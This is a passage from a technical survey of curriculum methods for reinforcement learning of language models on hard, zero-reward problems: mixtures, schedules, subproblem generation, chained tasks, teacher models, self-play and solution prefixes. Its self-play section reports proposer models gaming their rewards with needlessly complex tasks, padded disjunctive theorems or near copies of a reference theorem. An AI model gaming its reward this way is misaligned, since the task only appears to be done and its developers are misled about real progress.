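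The first proof also requires all the other examples to start far from the end, with none at intermediate distances. Ran-Milo and colleagues consider this requirement an artifact of their method. Both proofs assume a one-layer transformer without the usual softmax in its attention, trained with exact gradients and already more likely to step forward than backward. The main results held in experiments that relaxed several of these simplifications.

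They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of arithmetic equations in which variables depend on one another. After training only on problems of complexity 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems of that complexity. Training on an equal mixture of complexities 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%. A mixture that stopped at complexity 10, and so had no problems as hard as those in the test, still gave 91.6%. Training only on very simple examples failed, but including simple examples helped even when the researchers held the number of complexity levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed, so variety alone does not explain the gain.

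This experiment supports using short examples, but it does not test the case in which the model never succeeds, because an accuracy of 52.9% is far from near-zero reward.

### Letting the model's own results choose the problems

In an autocurriculum, the model's successes and failures decide which problems it trains on next. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, analyse a version that trains a series of models, each mainly on prompts that the earlier ones get wrong, and takes the most common answer among them. They assume that the starting model gives the correct reasoning a probability of at least 1/C on every prompt. To reach an accuracy of 1 − ε, training without a curriculum costs about d · C / ε rollouts, where d measures the complexity of the class of models. The autocurriculum costs about

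d · C + d / ε.

At C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 1,100 · d instead of 100,000 · d. The number is lower because the long search for a success is limited to prompts that the current models can't already solve. If a teacher supplies worked solutions on request, the same approach reduces the number of solutions needed from about d / ε to about d.

The theorem makes no assumption about prompt difficulty, and the method shifts training towards problems the model fails on instead of starting with easy ones. But the d · C term remains, so this kind of autocurriculum saves compute when successes are rare but does not make the first success easier to find.

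### Star graphs that four algorithms could not solve

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests a task that the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved. The task uses a star graph, which has a central node with several branches. The prompt lists the connections and names the end of one branch, and the model has to write the path from the centre to that end. In the main task, the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each. A model that picked a branch at random and traced it without error would succeed 10% of the time, so a success rate of zero suggests that the model had trouble tracing branches as well as finding the right one.

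They tried four algorithms, for up to 24 hours or 1,000 iterations each:

- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation
- VinePPO, which scores each step by the success of fresh continuations
- the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, which measure the change in another policy's success rate
- best-of-N fine-tuning, which rewards a set of outputs if any one of them is right

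All four stayed at zero, but they all learned a smaller graph with three branches of three nodes, which the starting model solved about 20% of the time. The implementations therefore worked when some successes were available.

Prakash and Buvanesh gave VinePPO more continuations, and trained it and the progress-reward method about five times as long as the others, without success. No continuation succeeded in these runs, so every step's advantage stayed at zero. When nearly every output fails, best-of-N fine-tuning puts very large weights on the failures, and the model degenerated into repeating the same characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented this but didn't lead to any learning.

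The progress rewards failed even when they were not zero. Prakash and Buvanesh used provers (policies that estimate whether a step helps) that solved about 65% and 85% of the large graphs. These provers gave non-zero advantages to at least half of the steps, but the trained model never solved the task, and its outputs often broke down into repetition. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. A dense reward can therefore be informative about the task without helping a particular policy.

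Changing the data solved the problem. They trained with plain Dr. GRPO on equal mixtures of the large graphs and smaller ones:

| Graphs added to the 10-by-10 graphs (branches by nodes) | Result on 10-by-10 graphs | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | No success | Nothing |
| 5 by 5 | About 85% solved | To search the branches |
| 2 by 5 | Did not help | To try two branches and then answer |
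| 5 by 2 | Did not help | To look up the answer in the list of connections |
| 2 by 5, 5 by 2 and 5 by 5 | Learned | To solve all four sizes |

With only the 2-by-5 or 5-by-2 graphs added, the training reward levelled off near 0.5, which means the model solved only the easy half of the mixture. A shortcut solves both kinds of graph but fails on larger ones. The 5-by-5 graphs require following a branch, backing out and trying another, as the large ones do. A model trained only on 5-by-5 graphs, the weaker of the two provers, solved about 65% of the large graphs.

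The last row is useful in practice because a developer often can't tell in advance which easier tasks will teach the right procedure. The model learned to search when trained on all of them, even though the smallest graphs encourage shortcuts. The evidence comes from one small model and one synthetic task that needs almost no outside knowledge, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the method extends to mathematics or programming.

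### Mathematics problems that slowed each other down

In competition mathematics, Qu and colleagues found the opposite. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts, and then added easy problems with a pass rate of about 30%. The table shows scores on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, a harder American contest.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@1 |
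|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

Adding easy problems to the training mixture lowered the success rate on the hard set, and adding more of them nearly eliminated the gain in pass@1. Problems with a pass rate of about 60% did more harm than those at 30%. Part of the drop could be dilution, since hard problems made up only about a fifth of the largest mixture. But dilution would have slowed progress from the start, and success on the hard problems instead rose faster at first when the mixture included easy ones, then levelled off below the run on hard problems alone.

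Qu and colleagues also trained on just two problems, one hard and one easy. With the hard problem alone, the reward stayed at zero until a lucky success, and then learning was fast. Adding an unrelated easy problem delayed learning considerably. A closely related easy problem, chosen because its text was similar to the hard problem's, did much less harm. The paper is inconsistent about whether the related problem helped slightly or still slowed learning compared with the hard problem alone.

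They attribute the slowdown to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns reward at the expense of tasks where it earns none. The gradient formula shows how this can happen. Let p_H and p_E be the pass rates on a hard and an easy problem, and μ_H and μ_E the directions that make their typical successes more probable. A small step along the gradient of p_H + p_E changes p_H in proportion to

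p_H² · ‖μ_H‖² + p_H · p_E · (μ_H · μ_E).

The first term is the progress on the hard problem that comes from training on it, and the second is the side effect of training on the easy problem. If μ_H and μ_E have equal length, the second term is the first multiplied by p_E / p_H and by the cosine of the angle between μ_H and μ_E. At p_H = 0.001 and p_E = 0.3, p_E / p_H is 300. If the cosine is 0.1, training on the easy problem contributes 30 times as much to progress on the hard problem as training on the hard problem does. A cosine of −0.01 is enough to make the hard problem's pass rate fall.

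The side effect fades as the model masters the easy problem, because the gradient of a solved problem is also close to zero. A lasting plateau must therefore have another cause, such as a policy that has become too narrow to find unusual solutions.

### What could explain the opposite results

The same formula can produce both outcomes, depending on whether the easy and hard tasks update the model in similar directions. A 5-by-5 graph and a 10-by-10 graph need the same search procedure, while two competition problems may have little in common beyond being mathematics. The two-problem experiment fits this explanation, since the related problem did less harm than an equally difficult unrelated one.

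The size of the gap in difficulty may also matter, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. The 2-by-5 and 5-by-2 graphs were much easier than the target and also lacked part of the procedure. Ran-Milo and colleagues' results suggest that a large gap is tolerable if the training set covers the levels in between, whereas Qu and colleagues' mixtures went directly from problems at 30% or 60% to problems near zero.

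The two studies also differ in how well training on hard tasks alone worked. On the star graphs it achieved nothing, so easier tasks could only help. It raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6% on Qu and colleagues' hard problems, so adding easy problems could slow down learning that was already under way. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from using a larger and newer model.

The results also depend on what the researchers measured. Qu and colleagues measured performance on the same hard problems they used in training, while Prakash and Buvanesh tested on new graphs. On the AIME and HMMT problems, models trained on mixtures with easy problems had higher pass@1 than models trained on hard problems alone. Easy problems therefore interfered with solving the 256 hard training problems but improved the model's mathematics in general.

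An experiment could add simplified versions of the hard problems in one run and unrelated problems with the same pass rates in another. Comparing the runs would show how much of the conflict comes from whether the easy and hard problems share a procedure. Without that evidence, easy tasks are safest to use when they clearly require the same steps as the target task, or when training on the target alone has already failed.

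### Fixed mixtures and easy-to-hard schedules

A schedule changes the mix of tasks during training, so that easy tasks dominate at first and hard ones later. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared several schedules, under the name E2H Reasoner, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*. They sorted problems into four levels, from trivial to hard, and kept a fifth, harder level for testing.

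The first experiments used fixed mixtures. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned nothing on Blocksworld from hard problems alone or from medium and hard ones together. Adding easy problems let it solve 55.5% of the easy level but none of the hard one. It solved some hard problems, about 21%, only when the mixture also included the trivial level. As with the star graphs, leaving out the easiest problems could keep a model from learning to solve the hardest ones.

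On MATH, training directly on the fifth level lowered this model's accuracy on that level from 8.2% to 3.7%, while training on the four easier levels raised it to 25.7%. For Llama 3.2 3B, both kinds of training lowered accuracy on the fifth level, from 13.6% to 7.6% with direct training and to 10.2% with the easier levels.

Their main schedule, E2H-G, gives level k (counted from 0 for trivial to 3 for hard) a sampling probability proportional to

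exp(−(x − k)² / (2σ²)), with x = 3 · (t / T)^β,

where t is the current training step and T the total. The centre of the distribution, x, moves from the easiest level to the hardest. A small β makes it leave the easy levels sooner, and a large σ keeps more levels in the mixture at once. With β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, a quarter of the way through training, x is 1.5. The easy and medium levels then supply about 49% of the problems each, and the trivial and hard levels about 1% each.

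The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hard level of each task. The cosine schedule, E2H-C, shifts the weights gradually from easy to hard and has no settings to tune.

| Training schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| Fixed equal mixture | 21.1% or 26.3% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level at a time | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
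| E2H-C | 0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| E2H-G, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| E2H-G, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| E2H-G, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

(The paper gives both figures for the fixed mixture on Blocksworld.)

The best setting of E2H-G beat the fixed mixture on all three tasks, but the best setting was not the same for every task. Parashar and colleagues' main comparison uses the best of the three settings, which makes the method look better than it would in practice. A developer who had to choose one setting in advance would have averaged about 33% with either of the first two and 22% with the third, compared with 28% to 30% with the fixed mixture. An adaptive sampler that aims for a pass rate of 50% did no better than the fixed mixture on Blocksworld or Countdown.

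A poor schedule can severely reduce accuracy. With Llama 3.2 3B, training one level at a time and the cosine schedule both ended with zero accuracy on every Blocksworld level except the trivial one. Parashar and colleagues attribute such failures to spending too long on trivial problems, which teaches the model short answers that don't work on other levels, and to forgetting earlier levels when training moves on. The fixed mixture is a sensible default because it avoids both problems and needs no tuning.

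Parashar and colleagues also derive a condition under which a curriculum needs fewer samples than direct training. They assume that direct training takes m times as many samples as the curriculum's last stage, and show that the curriculum needs fewer samples overall if m is large enough. In their three-stage example, m has to exceed about 1.77. The condition shows how many samples the early stages may use, but the derivation assumes the curriculum's benefit instead of proving it.

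### Whether training exceeds the starting model's abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argued that reinforcement learning usually does not teach a model anything new, and mostly increases how often it finds solutions it could already produce. They compared pass@k before and after training. Ordinary training often raised pass@1, but at large k the trained model did no better than the starting model, and sometimes worse. If training on easier tasks can make an unsolved task solvable, that seems to be an exception.

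Whether a curriculum gives a model a new ability depends partly on what counts as new. A language model gives every possible output some probability, so strictly speaking it can already produce any of them. In the six-step example, the starting model has a pass rate of one in a million and a pass@256 of 0.03%. A curriculum that brings the pass rate close to 1 literally only redistributes probability, but for practical purposes the model has gained an ability.

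Tests with large k can also overstate what the starting model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 tries. A correct answer at k = 256 is therefore weak evidence that the model found a valid solution.

*DELTA-Code* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a test that is harder to pass by luck. The researchers generated families of programming problems that the starting model failed in every one of many tries, then tested whether training could make it solve them. On some families, the reward stayed near zero for a long time before accuracy rose abruptly to almost perfect. Their training included aids such as a warm-up with partial rewards, whereas the star-graph experiment used only the outcome reward. There too, a model that had produced no successes learned to solve the task, writing ten-node paths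 that are hard to guess.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used Yue and colleagues' own measure to evaluate three rounds of training on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they sampled up to 256 solutions per problem to find the limit of the model's ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. This training raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a test problem in all 256 tries. They also failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved.

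The teacher's solutions bring in information from outside the model, so the gain can't be credited to the curriculum alone. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved no AIME 2024 problems at pass@1 and 16.7% at pass@256, which is below what uniform guessing would score. DeepSeek reports 86% for this model on the same contest. A short output limit or a strict answer format may have hidden many correct solutions, and part of the measured gain could come from the model learning to finish within the limit. Even without a curriculum, ordinary GRPO raised average pass@256 from 37.2% to 50.1% in Bu and colleagues' runs.

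## Constructing new tasks of the right difficulty

For many hard problems, nobody has written easier tasks to train on. A developer can construct them by splitting up a solved problem, chaining short problems together, writing a program that generates puzzles, or training a model to propose tasks. A constructed task needs a correct answer key as well as the right difficulty, and some of these methods cannot guarantee that the key is correct.

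### Splitting a hard problem into subproblems

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, turn a hard problem into a series of questions, like a multi-part exam problem. Their method, SCRL, needs a reference solution and works as follows:

1. A language model reads the reference solution and writes four questions of increasing difficulty, each with a single numerical answer. The last question is the original problem.
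2. The policy sees all four questions in one prompt and answers them in order, in separate marked blocks.
3. A program checks each answer. Correct answers after the first mistake earn nothing, so right, right, wrong, right becomes 1, 1, 0, 0.
4. The method computes GRPO's advantages separately for each question and applies them only to the tokens of that answer.
5. Half of the rollouts use this prompt and the other half use the original problem alone, as at test time.

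Suppose four rollouts answer three, two, one and zero questions correctly before their first mistake. With an outcome reward, this would be an all-fail group. Under SCRL, the three correct answers to the first question each get +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. On the third question, the one correct answer gets +1.73. Only the fourth question still gives no signal.

Jiang and colleagues trained on 1,024 hard competition problems. Compared with GRPO, SCRL raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 30.9% to 35.0% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 36.4% to 38.3% for Qwen3-14B-Base. For Llama3.2-3B-Instruct the gain was only 0.7 points. They also tested several alternatives on the 4B model, with averages over five of the benchmarks:

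| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the 1,024 hard problems | 40.3% |
| GRPO on 4,096 hard problems | 41.2% |
| GRPO on the 4,096 subproblems as separate tasks | 41.7% |
| SCRL, but with credit for correct answers after a mistake | 41.9% |
| SCRL's prompts, but with a reward only for the last question | 43.9% |
| SCRL | 44.2% |

Seeing more questions explains at most 1.4 of the 3.9 points gained. But rewarding each subproblem scores only 0.3 points higher than showing the subproblems and rewarding only the last answer, so most of the benefit seems to come from the subproblems acting as hints. For the AIME problem, a question about the integer points on the line 4x = 3y would reveal half of the factorisation. SCRL's rollouts were also about 1.5 times as long as GRPO's, and none of the controls matched that extra computation.

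The subproblems don't have to come from a strong model. The average was still 43.0% when Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote them instead of DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen also had the reference solution, so it only had to divide it up. *VERIFY-RL (2026)* instead sorts verified subproblems from easiest to hardest and trains on them as separate tasks.

SCRL's advantage over GRPO at large k comes mostly from preserving what the starting model could already do. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and IMO-Bench, pass@64 was 40.5% for the starting model, 41.4% after SCRL and 36.8% after GRPO.

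### Growing new problems from a solved one

*MagicBeanStalk* uses a hard problem as a template for new ones. The researchers first tested whether a simpler problem could supply the skill the model was missing. They took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in every sampled attempt, with no attempt cut off by the length limit, and obtained correct solutions from stronger models. For each problem, they wrote a simpler one that used some of the same reasoning steps and put the simpler problem and its worked solution in the prompt.

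With this example in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. Little of this gain was due to luck, since fresh attempts without help solved only 9.5% of a larger set of unsolved problems. The test had no control with an unrelated worked example, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the particular skill.

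The full method constructs training problems in four steps:

1. Teacher models solve the hard problem and split it into up to three simpler subproblems, then split those in turn, to a depth of at most three levels.
2. The method keeps a split only if showing the solved subproblems to a weaker model raises its accuracy on the problem above them.
3. At the bottom of the resulting tree, a teacher writes harder variants of the simplest subproblems. It then combines them level by level into new problems with the same logical structure as the original.
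4. The policy attempts each new problem eight times. The method keeps problems with one to seven successes and at least one correct solution that finishes within the length limit.

*MagicBeanStalk* produced at least one usable new problem for 74.7% of about 1,250 problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, compared with 43.8% for simply asking a teacher for variants. Extra sampling did not close the gap in quality. On 64 of the problems, the simpler approach used slightly more tokens than *MagicBeanStalk*. It produced a problem that preserved the original reasoning, was substantially new and had mixed outcomes for 13 of the 64, while *MagicBeanStalk* did so for 28.

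A training comparison supports the same conclusion. After one epoch on similar numbers of problems, training on *MagicBeanStalk*'s problems gave an average of 69.2% on four contests, compared with 65.3% for the original problems and 63.9% for direct variants. How the tasks are constructed therefore matters, though constructing them took far more computation than reusing the originals.

In the main experiment, training raised gpt-oss-120b's average over eight benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8% with an output limit of 16,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens the gain was only 1.5 points, so much of the improvement came from finishing within the shorter limit. However, accuracy on 47 harder contest problems still rose from 16.2% to 27.1% at 32,000 tokens. The trained model solved only 25.0% of the 1,250 original hard problems in eight new attempts.

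The answer keys come from language models, and some are probably wrong. Three other models checked 150 of the mathematics problems and unanimously rejected 8% of the answers. A majority confirmed only 80%, although some of the unconfirmed answers may have been too hard for the three models to check.

### Chaining short problems into long ones

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) build long problems from short ones with known answers, so they need no teacher model. They take questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and make each answer an input to the next question. In one chain, a babysitter earns $12 an hour for 50 minutes, which is $10. The next question is about a wallet that costs ten times that answer, and its answer is a shortfall of $5. The last question is how many pages a person writes in a year by sending a letter of that many pages to two friends twice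 a week. The final answer is 5 · 2 · 2 · 52 = 1,040, and the reward depends only on that number.

A program can compute the final answer by following the chain, and the developer can choose any length. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five, for 200 steps at each length. The table gives accuracy on new chains. The four trained models used the same amount of compute.

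| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Equal mixture of all lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

If errors were independent, the untrained model would solve 0.828² = 69% of the chains of two, about twice the actual rate. Carrying a result from one question to the next is therefore a separate difficulty, and training on single problems barely reduced it. Training on the equal mixture gave worse results than no training, even on chains of two, which made up a fifth of the mixture. This conflicts with the good results for fixed mixtures on other tasks, and could equally be due to a failed run or a weakness of mixtures.

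The gains extended to other tasks. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after ordinary training on GSM8K. Accuracy on propositional logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, but on geometry puzzles it fell slightly, from 3.7% to 2.6%.

### Why gradual lengthening needs polynomially many samples

Motwani and colleagues prove that lengthening the chains gradually can avoid an exponential cost. Let q_j be the probability of getting step j right when all earlier steps are right. The pass rate on a chain of h steps is then

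s_h = q_1 · q_2 · … · q_h,

and the squared signal-to-noise ratio is again proportional to N · s_h for N rollouts, so training directly on the full length H needs exponentially many rollouts per update.

The curriculum trains on length k until q_k reaches 1 − ε, then moves to length k + 1. For a success rate of at least c on the full chain, the developer sets (1 − ε)^H = c, which makes ε about −ln(c) / H. When training on step k begins, the model already completes the earlier steps with probability at least c, regardless of the chain's length. The signal is weakest near the end of a stage because failures at the new step have become rare. The squared ratio there is proportional to N · ε, so N needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε, and hence to H. The total over all stages is polynomial in H. Rewarding every step separately gives a similar saving under the same analysis.

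For a chain of 20 steps and a target of c = 0.5, each step must succeed about 96.6% of the time, and 1/ε is about 29. If every step started at a success rate of 0.5, direct training would succeed about once in a million rollouts.

The proof assumes that each length adds its own skill with separate parameters, that training on longer chains does not undo earlier learning, and that every new step starts with a success rate well above zero, which excludes chains with a step the model cannot do at all. It also requires that the gradient of q_k not shrink too quickly as the model masters the step. The experiment did not follow the rule of mastering each length before moving to the next. Even after training up to length five, the model solved 86.0% of single problems but 58.5% of pairs, which puts its success on the second step at roughly 68%.

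### Generators with a difficulty setting

A procedural generator is a program that creates problems from random numbers and a few settings, and computes the answers itself. Reasoning Gym, released in 2025, is a library of such generators, and the logic and geometry puzzles in Motwani and colleagues' tests come from it. The star graphs in the earlier experiments were also procedurally generated.

The AIME problem could also become a problem generator. A program would choose two lines and a range of coordinates, multiply the lines' equations together, and count the solutions by trying every pair of integers in the range. For the original lines, it would check 40,401 pairs and return 117 with a range of −100 to 100, or check 121 pairs and return 5 with a range of −5 to 5.

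This avoids wrong answer keys, if the program has no bugs, and supplies as many problems as the developer wants. But a lower setting does not always produce an easier problem that is useful. With the small range, the model could also find the solutions by trying pairs instead of factoring, but trying pairs becomes impractical with the larger range. Models learned similar shortcuts from the smallest star graphs.

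Later systems adjust the settings during training. RLVE (2025) and SCALER (2026) adapt the difficulty to the policy, and *Frontier Learning* searches over a generator's settings for problems that the current model sometimes solves. This keeps useful problems from running out as the model improves. The main limitation, as *MagicBeanStalk* notes, is that people have to write each generator, and the problems often differ in their details but not in the reasoning they require.

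### Rewarding a teacher for the student's progress

A language model can also learn to write the tasks. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, start with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a teacher and a student, and a set of problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts. Their method, SOAR, repeats the following loop:

1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 questions with answers. It never sees the hard problems.
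2. For each set, a copy of the student trains on the questions for ten steps.
3. Each trained copy attempts 64 of the hard problems. The teacher's reward for the set is the copy's accuracy minus the accuracy of the student before training, averaged over parallel runs.
4. The teacher trains on these rewards. When the recent average exceeds one percentage point, the best trained copy becomes the new starting student.

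They then trained fresh students on the most successful questions together with the hard problems, and tested them on other problems the model had failed 128 times. On MATH, pass@32 was 18.9%, compared with 9.6% after training on the hard problems alone. Giving the hard-only run four times as many rollouts per problem raised its score by only 2.8 points, so more sampling did not replace the new questions. This control does not match SOAR's total compute, since training the teacher takes up to 200 rounds with several student runs in each.

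Training on the official MATH training set, which contains many easier problems, worked better still. SOAR's questions gave about 75% of that gain, and 128 randomly chosen real problems did about as well as the full set. A developer who has suitable problems should therefore use them before training a teacher. Some question sets from the untrained teacher also worked well, and training mainly made the teacher produce good sets more reliably.

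Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that only 32.8% of the successful questions had a fully correct answer, and that 63% were well posed. One question asked for "the value of x" in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1) without saying what f(x) equals, and gave the answer as 2. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a model that has stopped improving, the structure of the questions matters more than whether the answers are correct. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because the question sets they compared also differed in diversity, and they did not correct the answers to the same questions and train again.

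The teacher's own reward can become sparse. If none of the question sets helps the student solve another hard problem, every set earns the same reward and the teacher learns nothing. *GASP* (2026) raises this objection for extremely hard targets. Rewards are coarse even when the teacher makes progress, because with 64 test problems, one more success changes accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

### Self-play and exploited rewards

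Most methods that train a task proposer use a reward that is easier to compute, based on how often the student solves the task. The idea predates language models. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017) describes one agent that sets tasks for another by acting in an environment. For example, the first agent walks down a hallway, and the second must walk back. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) adapts the roles of proposer and solver to language models.

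*Survive or Collapse* (2026) analyses a programming version of this setup, in which the proposer writes a program and an input. An interpreter runs the program to obtain the correct output, and a filter determines whether the task enters the training pool. The solver then predicts the output without running the program, and both models train on their rewards. Running the program gives a reliable answer to check the solver against, but does not ensure that the solver learns anything useful from the task.

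A common reward for the proposer is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, with no reward when s is 0 or 1. A task that the solver gets right once in eight tries earns 0.875, and one that it gets right half the time earns 0.5. The proposer can therefore raise its reward by making tasks needlessly complicated.

Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers with a reward for moderate difficulty. Questions from one of them led to little or no progress on the hard problems. On average, a sample of 128 questions from the three teachers had the diversity of about 11 distinct concepts, compared with 35 for the untrained teacher and 32 to 35 for teachers rewarded for the student's progress.

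In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in much longer runs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. For each unsolved theorem, the proposer writes a simpler related one, and the solver attempts it eight times. Their method, SGS, multiplies the difficulty reward by a score from a third model, the guide, which judges whether the new theorem is relevant and clearly stated.

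Without the guide, over 80% of the proposed theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The proposer produced more theorems that the solver could train on, but the solver proved fewer of the target theorems. A curve fitted to the results predicts that SGS would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it. The fits vary by about 1.1 points, so the guide's long-run benefit is uncertain.

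Showing the proposer the unsolved theorems mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the guide and the target theorems from the proposer's prompt, it still found difficult problems, but the solver did no better on the targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The solver can also cause the process to fail. Under a group-based algorithm similar to GRPO, the solver's outputs became nearly identical, so it solved most tasks either every time or never, and the proposer's reward disappeared.

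*CompassPlay* (2026) bases the reward for a proposed task on a direct estimate of whether the task helps, rather than on its difficulty. The reward is the cosine between the gradient for a correct solution to the task and the gradient for solutions to reference problems. In programming self-play with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on programming and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs. The mathematics gain is uncertain because the result varied by almost three points between runs.

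This reward is exploitable too. In a Lean experiment, the proposer saw the theorem whose proof served as the reference, and by iteration 75 about 96% of its eligible proposals were near copies of that theorem. Under the difficulty reward, the share fell below 1%. A modified reward, which multiplied the cosine by a measure of how much the proposal's wording differed from the theorem's, suppressed the copying. In a single run of each, the modified reward matched the difficulty reward's final coverage of the target theorems with 40% fewer GPU-hours.

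*CompassPlay* also compares the compute used by SOAR and the gradient method. A reimplementation of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours for 20 rounds, because each round required 16 student training runs. The gradient method took 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps and reached higher accuracy.

### AlphaProof's variants of a single problem

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof constructs tasks around one problem at test time. When AlphaProof has failed to prove a theorem in Lean even after a long search, a language model writes many variants of the theorem, such as simplifications and generalisations. AlphaProof then trains on these variants by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking the proofs, and the adapted system attempts the original theorem.

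Lean makes badly translated problems usable as well. For AlphaProof's main training, a language model translated about a million ordinary-language problems into 80 million Lean statements. Some did not match the original problem or were false, but the system could try to prove or disprove each one, and Lean verified the result without needing an answer key.

Training on variants raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points on two benchmarks, one from the International Mathematical Olympiad and one from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. The baseline was a search that used 12 hours on one Google TPU chip per problem. Training on variants used hundreds of TPU-days per problem. Many of the new solutions came in the first 50 TPU-days, but even that is 100 times the compute used by the search. The gain therefore reflects both the variants and much more compute.

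Bailey and colleagues' experiments better separate the effect of new problems from that of extra compute. In one run, they kept the proposer fixed, as AlphaProof does, and compared methods at equal numbers of generated outputs. Training with the fixed proposer still beat ordinary reinforcement learning, so the new problems helped beyond the extra compute. It did worse than training with a trained proposer because the solver soon learned to solve the kinds of problems the fixed proposer generated, and fewer and fewer of them provided a learning signal.

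## Starting the model partway: solution prefixes and hints

A developer who already has a solution to a hard problem can give the model the opening part of it, called a prefix, and have the model write the rest, instead of constructing an easier problem. The verifier scores the final answer as usual, and the update covers only the tokens that the model wrote. If the prefix raises the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.3, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both a success and a failure rises from 0.8% to 94%. The model gets no prefix at test time, so the method is useful only if training with prefixes improves performance without them.

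### Backward curricula

The AIME problem has four steps, from the factorisation to the final count. If the model gets each step right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in 10,000 tries. A backward curriculum first gives the model the first three steps and leaves only the last, which takes about ten tries. Once the model has mastered that step, the curriculum gives it two steps, then one, then none. As with gradually longer tasks, each stage adds only one uncertain step, so the first successes at the four stages take about 40 tries in total.

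A backward curriculum doesn't need a separate answer key for each stage, because the verifier always compares the final answer with 117. The calculation assumes that a step the model learned to take after someone else's writing works equally well after its own writing.

In 2018, Salimans and Chen used this idea to train an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration. The agent started near the end of the demonstration, and the starting point gradually moved towards the beginning. In 2024, Xi and colleagues applied the idea to language models with R3, a reverse curriculum reinforcement learning method that moves the starting point back through a correct solution and mixes examples from several stages.

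Zhu and Han measured how much help Qwen3-1.7B needs on the 147 problems it had failed in all 64 attempts. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote a step-by-step solution to each problem. Qwen3-1.7B received some of these steps in its prompt and then wrote a complete solution of its own.

| Share of the teacher's solution shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass@8 | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

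The first quarter of the solution has the largest effect, probably because it often reveals the approach. The result at 100% is weak evidence about reasoning, since a complete solution normally includes the answer. Its ceiling is also below a perfect score, because the teacher failed on 11 of the problems.

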